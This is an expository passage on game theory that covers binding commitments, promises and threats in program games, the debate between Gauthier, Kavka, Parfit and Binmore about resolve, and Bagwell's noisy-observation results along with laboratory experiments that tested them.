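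Suppose Rose could suspend either of CliqueBot's clauses just before it took effect. If the programs don't match, CliqueBot defects, and Rose has no reason to interfere because defecting is her dominant action. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the defection clause is therefore a warning in Schelling's sense, a statement of what Rose would do anyway.

For CliqueBot to work, only its cooperation clause has to be binding. Bill's program cooperates after a match, so Rose would get 2 if hers cooperated too and 3 if it defected. The cooperation clause is therefore a promise that she would like to break. If only this clause is binding, Bill can still count on cooperation after a match and defection after a mismatch. If only the defection clause is binding, he expects Rose to defect in either case.

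Schelling also uses the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate promises. If both players move at the same time, each must be able to promise to cooperate. If one moves after seeing the other's action, only the second player needs this ability. The first can then cooperate, knowing that the second is bound to reciprocate.

The defection clause still helps to deter Bill, because he would have no reason to submit CliqueBot if Rose's program cooperated with everyone. But Rose does not have to bind herself to defect, just as a homeowner needs no special commitment to call the police.

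With Harm added to the game, Rose could submit a program that cooperates with its own text and plays Harm against any other. If Bill submits an unconditional defector, Harm gives Rose −3, while defecting would give her 0. She would rather defect than punish him, so the Harm clause is a threat in the full sense. The cooperation clause is still a promise, so both clauses must be binding.

One of Schelling's examples has the same structure. Bill moves first, and Rose needs to bind herself both to punish him if he chooses left and to spare him if he chooses right. The threat alone would fail, because without the promise he would do even worse by choosing right. Schelling compares this with getting spies to give themselves up, where the authorities have to promise them immunity as well as threaten to pursue them.

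With Harm available, Rose can also write a program that needs a binding threat but no promise. Suppose her program defects if Bill has submitted an unconditional cooperator and plays Harm otherwise. Bill gets −1 if he submits the cooperator and at most −2, by defecting against Harm, if he submits anything else, so he complies and Rose gets 3. She has no reason to change her program's action after he complies, because defecting is already her best choice. Only the Harm clause has to be binding, and Rose uses it to force Bill into an outcome that is worse for him than mutual defection.

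The game of Chicken shows that the same program text can contain a warning in one game and a threat in another. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

Suppose Rose's program swerves if the text of Bill's program matches its own and drives straight on otherwise. After a match, Rose would get 2 by swerving and 3 by driving on, so she again needs a binding promise. But if Bill submits a program that always drives straight on, her program does the same and they crash. She gets 0 when she could have got 1 by swerving, so the clause for mismatches is now a threat. If Bill knew that she could override it, he would submit the program that always drives on and collect 3.

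The next table compares what Rose gets by following each clause with the most she could get by overriding it.

| Game | Other program | Rose's clause | Following it | Overriding it | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Matches and cooperates | Cooperate | 2 | 3 | Promise |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Differs and defects | Defect | 0 | −1 | Warning |
| Prisoner's dilemma with Harm | Differs and defects | Harm | −3 | 0 | Threat |
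| Chicken | Matches and swerves | Swerve | 2 | 3 | Promise |
| Chicken | Differs and drives on | Drive on | 0 | 1 | Threat |

### Binding by device and binding by resolve

A program binds its owner. People sometimes hope to bind themselves in the same way by firmly resolving to do something. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can form such a resolution while knowing that they would later have good reasons to abandon it.

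Kavka considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If it bluffs, its enemy will probably find out. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka argues that forming the intention could nevertheless be right, because it would probably prevent the attack and never have to be carried out.

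A rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, because someone who recognises conclusive reasons against an act cannot rationally intend to perform it, even on a condition that will probably never arise. Vowing to retaliate would not help. The leader would have to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves.

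A retaliation machine would remove the need for this change of character, because the leader would only have to intend to switch it on. This does not settle the moral question, since the machine might still kill millions of people if deterrence failed.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that resolve can sometimes replace a commitment device. He discusses Kavka's 1983 puzzle, in which a wealthy scholar will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you will already have the money or not, so drinking seems to bring only illness. If you know you will see it this way, you cannot form the intention and will not get the money.

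Gauthier imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the scholar accepted this as proof of your intention, the arrangement would be worth the uncomfortable night. Gauthier argues that it would be better still to decide to drink the toxin and then drink it. A way of reasoning that lets you make such decisions serves your aims better than one that forces you to rely on the tube.

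He does not think that people should keep every commitment. His test says it is rational to honour an assurance if you still expect to do better by honouring it than if you had made no commitment. Suppose a farmer gets help with the harvest by sincerely promising to help a neighbour in return. Keeping the promise takes some work, but the farmer is still better off than if they had harvested alone.

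Failed threats usually do not pass the test. In another of Gauthier's examples, two neighbours jointly maintain a lane. One wants to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane decay, but would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if they had never made it. A rational person who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

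Gauthier's test gives different results for CliqueBot's promise and the threat to use Harm. Keeping the promise gives Rose 2, whereas mutual defection without any commitments would give her 0. A rational person could therefore keep this promise by resolve alone, if the other player could recognise the intention. Carrying out the Harm threat after it has failed gives her −3 instead of 0, so she would need a device to bind herself to it.

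Gauthier allows an exception for policies. A company that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money in one case but still do better overall than if it had no such policy. Retaliating can then be rational even when it loses money. The exception does not cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would do the threatener more harm if carried out than the whole policy could ever make up for. Gauthier concedes that he overlooked this limit when he earlier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence.

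The main objection is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The first person then carelessly threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The second person's disposition leads him to refuse, so he will die.

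Gauthier replied that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has made their lives go worse. Parfit then supposes that the same disposition saved the man's life earlier, so on balance it has still benefited him. By Gauthier's standard it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die, which Parfit finds absurd. Gauthier's exception for policies has a similar problem, because it also counts past benefits in favour of an act that now brings only losses.

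Parfit notes that under the ordinary theory of self-interest, as under Gauthier's view, people should acquire useful dispositions if they can. The two views differ on whether it is rational to act on those dispositions later, and that question does not arise for someone who submits a program. Rose can believe that playing Harm after a failed threat would be irrational and still have good reason to submit a program that does it, because she will not have to make that choice herself.

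## Why a program's punishment clause faces no later test

In a repeated game, a player who has threatened a punishment must decide whether to carry it out after the other player defects. For the threat to be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, punishing must then be at least as good for that player as any alternative. In a program game, players make no further choices after submitting their programs, so a punishment clause can be part of an equilibrium even if carrying it out would leave its owner worse off than any alternative would.

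### Four rules of the program game

The argument uses four rules:

1. A player's only choice is which program to submit.
2. Both players submit their programs without having seen the other's.
3. The program that a player submits is the program that runs.
4. Each program receives the true text of the other program.

In the game tree, Rose chooses a program first. Bill then chooses without knowing which one she chose, so he cannot tell which of his positions he has reached. A subgame has to start at a position that the players know they have reached, so none starts at Bill's choice. The computer then runs both programs and works out the payoffs, and neither player has anything left to decide. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

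Trockel protected the chain store's threat in the same way, but he had to change the order of moves in Selten's game. The program game needs no such change because its players submit complete programs from the start.

The first three rules protect a threat from reconsideration, but they don't make it effective. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma satisfies them too, if we treat "cooperate" and "defect" as very short programs. Nobody decides anything after choosing, and both players still defect, because Rose's action cannot respond to Bill's. Her punishment clause can respond to Bill's program only because her own program reads its true text. If her program misreads the text, or Bill fakes it, the clause may punish the wrong program, but Rose still has nothing to decide. If someone can replace the submitted program before it runs, they again have a decision to make after submission.

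Tennenholtz notes that the computer works out which action each program selects but need not be the authority that carries the actions out. His model assumes that the selected actions are carried out. If the computer only printed "Harm" and left Rose to act on it, she would face the kind of choice that subgame perfection tests, and she would not choose Harm.

### Playing Harm in a single game

Suppose Rose and Bill both submit the program "cooperate if the other program's text equals mine, otherwise play Harm". The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program plays Harm and he gets at most −2, which is at least 4 less. The same holds for Rose, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

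In the repeated game, the threat of Harm was credible only if cooperation followed the punishment and the players were patient enough. The threat in the program game requires neither a later round nor patient players.

If Rose softens the clause before submitting, changing "play Harm" to "defect", her text no longer matches Bill's, so his program plays Harm against her. She then gets at most −2 instead of 2.

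The Harm program can be her best choice even if she is fairly unsure what Bill will submit. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* that he has submitted a different program. The Harm program earns her 2 if the texts match and −3 if they don't, or 2 − 5*q* on average. Any other program earns at most −2 against Bill's Harm program and at most 3 against anything else, so its average is at most −2 + 5*q*. The Harm program is therefore her best choice if *q* is at most 2/5, so no other program dominates it, even though defecting dominates Harm as an action.

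In this example CliqueBot would support mutual cooperation just as well, and the players would lose less if the texts failed to match. Threatening harm makes a difference when the players want an outcome that the threat of defection could not enforce.

### Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can achieve it on average when each chooses an action, or randomises between actions, independently of the others. It is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff.

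To prove that programs can enforce any such combination, Tennenholtz constructs a single text that every player submits. It lists the strategy each player should follow to produce the desired payoffs. For every player, it also lists the strategies with which the others can hold that player to the minimax payoff. When it runs, each copy does the following:

1. It compares the other players' programs with its own text, one after another.
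2. If it finds a program that differs, it plays its part in holding that program's owner to the minimax payoff, and stops.
3. If all the programs match, it plays its owner's part in the desired outcome.

If everyone submits this text, they get the desired payoffs. If one player submits something else, the others' programs hold that player to the minimax payoff, which is no better than the desired one, so nobody gains by deviating alone.

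The other half of the theorem is easy to prove for two players. Either player can submit a program that ignores the other's text and randomises to maximise its worst-case expected payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this secures the minimax payoff, so no equilibrium can give a player less.

The result closely resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, as Tennenholtz notes, but the proof is much shorter. Fudenberg and Maskin had to give the punishers a reason to carry out the punishment. Tennenholtz did not need to, because a program written to hold another player to the minimax payoff does so however much this lowers its owner's payoff.

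For the same reason, program equilibria can be very bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with Harm, the minimax payoff is −2. Suppose both players submit a program that plays Harm or defects with equal probability if the two texts match, and always plays Harm if they don't. Harm gives its user −3. Defecting gives −2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of −1. Each player therefore gets −2 on average, and neither can get more by submitting a different program. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 4 more.

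### Lawyers and lotteries

Programs are only one way to make conditional commitments. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues study *conditional devices* of any kind, such as newspaper advertisements, contracts and lawyers. Each player chooses a device, which then picks an action based on the device the other player chose.

Every device must determine a definite action against every device it could meet. This rules out an advertisement that promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If two shops placed it, each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting devices respond to each other rather than to the resulting actions.

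In their main example, a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive, and each can hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The table uses the payoffs from the cap story, listing the row player's first, and ignores legal fees.

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Alone, cooperative | Alone, aggressive |
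|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alone, cooperative** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Alone, aggressive** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice in every column, and strictly better in the first, so hiring one is weakly dominant. CliqueBot follows the same rule but is not weakly dominant in the full program game, because somebody could write a program that rewards unconditional defectors. None of the four devices available to the couple does that.

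The last two rows and columns make the commitments *voluntary*. Kalai and colleagues require that a player can still choose any action of the original game without committing to it beforehand. The other player's device may detect that someone is acting alone, but it must not detect which action they will take. A flexible lawyer is therefore equally aggressive towards both kinds of unrepresented spouse.

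Kalai and colleagues also extend Tennenholtz's theorem to outcomes that require coordinated randomness. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market:

| | Bill enters | Bill stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Rose stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The firms would do best to toss a coin and let the winner enter alone, which earns each 5 on average. Tennenholtz's equilibria don't allow this, because each program randomises separately. If each enters with probability *p*, each earns an average of *p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9*p*². This is highest at *p* = 5/9, where each earns 25/9, or about 2.78.

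The solution is a device with three parts: a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players describe the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw the outcome. For example, if Rose picks 0.7 and Bill picks 0.6, the result is 0.3, so Rose gets the market if the lottery lets her enter on any result below 0.5. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback actions.

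Neither player can rig the draw, because as long as Bill picks his number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number Rose picks. If she describes a different lottery, she faces the fallback action Bill chose to hold her to her minimax payoff. With such devices, players in any two-player game can achieve every individually rational outcome, including those that need a shared lottery. Kalai and colleagues call this result a *commitment folk theorem*.

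In the entry game, the fallback action is to enter, which each firm would want to do anyway if the descriptions differed. But the loser of the lottery gets 0 by staying out and could get 1 by entering. As with CliqueBot, only the promise to forgo a gain after a match has to be binding.

### Submitting programs in turn

Suppose Rose submits her program first, and Bill reads it before submitting his. Each program Rose might submit starts a subgame in which Bill chooses his reply. Subgame perfection requires Bill to submit a program that is best for him given hers. It does not require each clause of Rose's program to be best for her when it runs, because she makes no choice after submitting it.

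If Rose submits the program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise plays Harm, Bill copies it and both get 2. She does better with the program from the previous section, which exploits an unconditional cooperator and plays Harm against everything else. Bill then submits the unconditional cooperator, and Rose gets 3. No one can earn more than 3 in this game, so Rose gets it in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If they submitted their programs at the same time, this outcome would be only one of many equilibria.

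Rose has an advantage even without Harm. Suppose her program defects with probability *q* against a program that always cooperates, and always defects against any other program. Bill gets 2 − 3*q* if he submits the program that always cooperates and at most 0 otherwise, so he submits it whenever *q* is below 2/3. If *q* is just below 2/3, Rose gets 2 + *q*, or almost 2.67.

Bill could try to resist by announcing that he will submit a program that always plays Harm unless Rose submits an unconditional cooperator. Once she has submitted her own program instead, carrying out the threat would give him −3, while complying would give him −1. Like the chain store's threat, his is empty because he can still choose what to do after she has submitted hers. To make the threat credible, he would have to bind himself before Rose submits.

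Earlier writers had considered games in which only one player's choice is conditional. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) trace the idea that a player can benefit from such a choice to Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining, though they find that he does not make it entirely clear whether the players move in turn. In a 1971 book, Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the self-recognising BASIC program) let one player at a time respond to the other's action, while the other had to choose a fixed action.

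### When the owner can interrupt the program

Programs that exchange encrypted messages often run on the players' own computers. Each program follows a *protocol*, a set of instructions for what to send in every round, but an owner who sees an advantage may make the program stop following it halfway. The owner can then make choices after the game has started, so empty threats become possible again.

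Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, looked for a test of credibility for cryptographic protocols. Subgame perfection is too strict because it requires the best response to every message. The best response to an encrypted message may be to break the encryption. No practical program can do this for most messages, but for any single message there is a short program with the right answer built in. A protocol would therefore fail subgame perfection whenever its security depended on a player's inability to break the encryption.

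Nash equilibrium, on the other hand, is too permissive. In one of their examples, Rose picks a secret string, scrambles it and sends the result to Bill. Anyone can do the scrambling, but nobody can feasibly reverse it. Bill replies with a guess at the secret. The message 0 has a special role, as the payoffs show:

| | Rose | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Both send 0** | 2 | 2 |
| **Only one sends 0** | −2 | −2 |
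| **Neither sends 0, Bill guesses right** | −1 | 1 |
| **Neither sends 0, Bill guesses wrong** | 1 | −1 |

Suppose both players plan to choose at random among all messages other than 0. Bill almost always guesses wrong, so Rose gets about 1 and Bill about −1. Rose has no reason to send 0, since Bill plans to reply with something else, which would give her −2. Bill cannot improve his chances of guessing right either, so apart from a negligible chance of success, the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if Rose did send 0, Bill would get 2 by replying with 0 and −2 by following his plan, so his threat is empty and Rose can ignore it.

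Gradwohl and colleagues define an *empty threat* as one that a player would gain by defying, if the other player then responded rationally. They determine what is rational by working backwards from the last move. At each move, they compare what the player gets by departing from the plan with what the player gets by following it, assuming in both cases that nobody acts on an empty threat afterwards. A *threat-free Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat at any point.

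This test rejects Bill's plan to answer 0 with a random message but allows his failure to reverse the scrambling, because Rose would only lose if he managed it. Subgame perfection treats both as mistakes. Gradwohl and colleagues rule out only the mistake that keeps the other player from a move they would otherwise make. They also allow a small margin of error, since a player always has some chance of breaking a code by luck.

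The Harm clause fails this test if Rose can interrupt her program. Suppose Bill acts first, and Rose's program is set to cooperate if he cooperates and to play Harm otherwise. Her rational response is to defect whatever he does, which gives him −1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. He therefore gains by defecting, and the threat of Harm does not deter him.

Gradwohl and colleagues assume that players choose their machines before play begins and cannot change them later. They need this assumption because a limit on computing power makes sense only for a machine as a whole, not for its response to one particular message. They nevertheless test how a player would respond if able to reconsider. This test would serve no purpose in Tennenholtz's model, because the owners have already submitted their programs to the computer and take no further part in the game.

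### Programs that simulate or search for proofs

A program that compares two texts is plainly a mechanism. Other programs analyse their opponents in much more elaborate ways and can seem to decide whether to punish, so one might ask whether they have an incentive to do it.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to *k* characters long for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against an unconditional defector, the search ends without a proof and the program returns "defect".

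Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why they cooperate. Suppose a formal system can prove that, if a proof of some statement exists, the statement is true. Then the system can prove the statement. DUPOC meets this condition because a short enough proof that it cooperates with its copy would cause it to cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

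The same reasoning produces the opposite result for CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. A proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would cause it to defect, so the proof exists, and both copies defect. Rose might submit CUPOD because it looks more generous, and regret it afterwards. But her regret can't change the outcome, because the two programs determined it as soon as the players submitted them, even if nobody had worked it out. She could have avoided that outcome only by submitting a different program.

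Barasz and colleagues warn against treating such programs as people. They see nothing wrong with defecting against a program that always cooperates. They compare it to a cold virus that could make you much sicker but doesn't, which nobody would repay by infecting their friends.

Simulation also looks like a decision. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting another, and the chain ends.

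The copying rule resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. The comparison shows what the program gains by being binding. Suppose Rose submits the simulating program, and Bill's program cooperates with it with probability *p*. Rose's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. Bill gains 3 if her program cooperates and loses 1 if his own does, so his expected payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*. If ε is below 2/3, he does best by always cooperating. Two simulating programs are therefore in equilibrium.

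In a repeated game, tit for tat deters defection when δ ≥ 1/3, which matches the simulating program's condition with δ in place of 1 − ε. If Bill defects once anyway and Rose copies him, they take turns defecting from then on, and she gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, which is worth (3 − δ)/(1 − δ²). If she overlooks his defection, both return to cooperation, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) to her. Overlooking it is better for her whenever δ is above 1/3, so tit for tat is not subgame perfect in that range. The simulating program retaliates regardless, so its equilibrium does not depend on whether Rose would want to retaliate after a defection.

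With three players, simulation may never end, because a program that simulates both of the others starts up to two new runs, each of which may start two more. Simulating just one randomly chosen opponent doesn't solve the problem, because a simulated defection may itself be a punishment for a third player's defection, and the program cannot tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then achieve any feasible payoffs above the minimax level. They prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

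### Does the model assume what it should explain?

All of this depends on the rule that the submitted program is the one that runs. A critic can object that this rule is itself the commitment that needs explaining. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, raised this objection against Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, an earlier defence of the idea that resolve can replace a commitment device. Binmore argued that announcing a commitment is different from making one, that commitments need something to enforce them, and that a theory that omits enforcement is circular.

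Binmore follows the Nash program, in which theorists must model everything negotiators can do, including making threats, as formal moves in a game and then look for the game's equilibria. He illustrates the danger of skipping this step with two people, Adam and Eve, who have to divide a sum of money, say $10. Adam makes his demand first, then Eve makes hers, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. Eve's threat to demand $5 whatever happens would be as empty as the chain store's, because once Adam has demanded $9, she would rather take $1 than nothing.

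Gauthier called the strongest threats in Nash's bargaining theory idle because the bargainers would never choose to act on them. Binmore answered that bargainers who reach an agreement never act on their threats, but the terms of the agreement still depend on what would have happened without one. Likewise, the Harm clause never takes effect when both players submit it, but it is why neither submits anything else.

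Binmore objects to threats with no visible source of enforcement. When another economist, Hervé Moulin, designed a bargaining game with a referee, Binmore asked who had organised the game, where the referee came from, and what made the players obey the rules. The same questions apply to the computer that runs Rose's and Bill's programs. According to Barasz and colleagues, in 1987 Binmore analysed games between machines that read each other's code, and he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

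Kalai and colleagues answer part of the objection with a model in which choosing a device is a formal move and the players choose their devices in equilibrium, as the Nash program requires. Nobody has to commit, because everyone can still play the original game. Whoever sets up the devices needs to know only which actions are available, not how the players value the outcomes. The players then cooperate without an authority telling them what to do.

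However, "voluntary" here means only that Bill is free not to commit himself. He has no protection from Rose's commitments. If her device plays Harm against anyone who acts alone, he will suffer a large loss by refusing to commit.

The model also doesn't explain why a device does what its owner chose. A flexible lawyer has to stay cooperative after meeting another flexible lawyer, even though the client would earn 3 instead of 2 if the lawyer turned aggressive. Kalai and colleagues compare devices to contracts, which courts can enforce. A program can also be enforced by running it on a computer that neither player controls. But if it runs on Rose's own computer and she can stop it at any time, Binmore's objection applies in full.

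Without enforcement, even a trade that both sides want can fail. Binmore imagines a buyer and a seller of heroin who can't go to court and don't trust each other. They could exchange the drug and the money in many small steps, so that neither can run off with much. But in his model, the person who makes the last payment gains a cent by keeping it. Knowing this, the other has no reason to make the payment before it, and so on back to the start, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium they never trade. Binmore avoids this result by supposing that real people don't care about a cent. Two players who could submit binding programs would not need this assumption, because each program could hand over everything at once if the other did the same.

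## Reading code with errors

A program can reward a matching program only if it recognises one. The program game assumes that each program receives the other's true text, but the copy may contain errors, or a program may have to judge its opponent from a few tests or a description. Economists have studied a similar problem in games where one player commits first and the other receives an unreliable report of that move.

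### Bagwell's example

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's entire advantage.

Suppose Rose and Bill run competing firms. Rose can expand her output or hold it steady, and Bill can cut his output or hold it steady. The table lists Rose's payoff first and uses the numbers for Bagwell's example from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016).

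| | Bill cuts | Bill holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Rose holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Rose and Bill decide at the same time, Rose holds, because holding earns her 1 more whatever Bill does. Bill's best reply is to hold too, and each gets 4. If Bill sees Rose's decision before making his own, she does better by expanding. He then gets 2 by cutting and 1 by holding, so he cuts and she gets 5.

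Now suppose that Bill sees only a report of Rose's decision, which is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that she has expanded, he will treat a report that she held as an error and cut anyway. But if he cuts regardless of the report, Rose can hold and get 6 instead of 5, so she will not expand. If he is certain that she has held, he will dismiss any report that she expanded and hold too. Expanding would then give her 3 instead of 4, so she will hold. So in the only equilibrium without randomising, both hold and Bill ignores the report.

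Even a report that is wrong only once in a million times is useless to someone who is already certain what Rose decided. If the report is infallible, Bill can't dismiss it as a mistake, and subgame perfection requires him to give his best reply to what Rose has actually done. No subgame starts at his move when the report can be wrong, because either decision could have produced it.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the general result that if the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions, the noisy game and the game in which both players move at once have exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria.

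### When the leader randomises

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the leader randomises and the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation.

With a 1% error rate, Rose expands with probability 0.99 in this equilibrium. If Bill gets a report that she expanded, he cuts. If he gets a report that she held, either she expanded and the report is wrong (probability 0.99 × 0.01) or she held and the report is right (probability 0.01 × 0.99). These probabilities are equal, so Bill is indifferent between cutting and holding, and he cuts with probability 0.49. That makes Rose indifferent between expanding and holding, and she earns about 4.99.

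For an error rate ε, Rose expands with probability 1 − ε, and after a report that she held, Bill cuts with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). Bill's probability would be negative for ε above 1/4, so the equilibrium exists only if the report is right at least 75% of the time, which matches Turocy's computation. For smaller error rates, a third equilibrium also exists, in which Rose expands with probability only ε.

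Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of how players choose among these equilibria, which selects the one in which Rose almost always expands. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the defence of commitment to any number of leaders and followers. They show that, for all but exceptional payoffs, the game with small noise has equilibria close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of markets where this result fails because the payoff from committing depends on prices that other people set.

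### The value of looking

A follower who can observe perfectly but has to pay to do so may have no reason to look. If Bill is certain that Rose has expanded, he won't pay even a cent to check. Rose can then hold without his noticing, so her commitment is worthless again.

In Bagwell's example, randomising solves this problem too. Suppose Bill loses *k* by looking, where *k* is less than 1/2. If Rose expands with probability 1 − *k*, Bill is indifferent between looking and cutting without looking, since looking spares him a loss of 1 when she has held. If he looks half the time, Rose gets 5 from expanding and an average of (6 + 4)/2 = 5 from holding, so she keeps the full value of her commitment.

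Randomising does not help in every game. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard models, including ordinary competition in quantities, a small cost of observing the leader's action gives the players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the action were unobservable. Commitment regains its value when the model assumes that players make mistakes rather than that they are fully rational.

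Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that all these negative results share the unrealistic assumption that the follower is completely certain about the leader's behaviour without having observed it. Real followers have some doubt about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so they have a reason to look and to respond to what they see. This gives the leader a reason to commit.

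In their main example, the follower sees the leader's action with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. The leader earns 7 by committing if the follower gives way. A leader who doesn't commit earns 6 if the follower sees this and stands firm, and 10 if the follower sees nothing and gives way. If the follower expects commitment, not committing therefore earns 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is no more than 7 if *p* is at least 3/4. Commitment then holds without any randomising, even if the follower misses up to a quarter of the leader's actions. This follower can't dismiss an unwelcome report as an error, as Bagwell's could, because whatever it sees is true.

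Doubt about the other player also drives the reputation models of the chain store, in which entrants think the incumbent might be committed to fighting. In these models, a small mistake about the noise can do more damage than the noise itself. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones and may be a type committed to a fixed pattern of behaviour. If the short-lived players are even slightly wrong about the signals the committed type would produce, reputation can lose its entire effect. For example, if they expect a committed firm to satisfy 95% of its customers when no firm can satisfy more than 94%, a firm's record will fall short of their expectations however faithfully it imitates the committed type.

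### Experiments with noisy signals

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction with 142 students in Berlin. The payoffs had the same structure as in Bagwell's example. A leader earned 4.80 German marks by committing if the follower gave way, and 3.20 if both held. Players kept their roles but met a new opponent in every round.

In the noisy versions, leaders wrote their decision on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. They then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or its opposite on the outside. Followers had to respond before opening the envelope.

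| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round | Commitment outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%, five rounds** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| **99%, five rounds** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| **90%, five rounds** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| **90%, ten rounds** | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

Bagwell's prediction fit the results well only in the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders chose not to commit. With experience, leaders committed more often at both noise levels. They committed less reliably when the signal was perfect. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, since many leaders switched in later rounds for no apparent reason.

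Followers seem to have simply believed the signal. After a signal that the leader had committed, they failed to give way in only about 8% of cases, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they always ignore the signal. After the opposite signal, they failed to give way in 88 of 102 cases. This is more often than in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, which predicts 51% with 1% noise and 63% with 10% noise, although the leaders' behaviour fits that equilibrium fairly well.

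The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four signal qualities and again finds no support for Bagwell among experienced players. However, *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) reports that followers in the published experiment ignored only small amounts of noise, and that play moved to the outcome without commitment when the noise was high. In a follow-up study, *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller tested whether followers gave way simply because they knew that the leader had moved first, and found that the quality of the signal was responsible.

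These experiments gave each player only two actions. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, reports that the prediction of full commitment was nearly perfect in such small games but much less accurate when each player had twenty possible outputs. Noise may not explain the difference, because leaders in similar large games also produced less than predicted when followers could see their output exactly.

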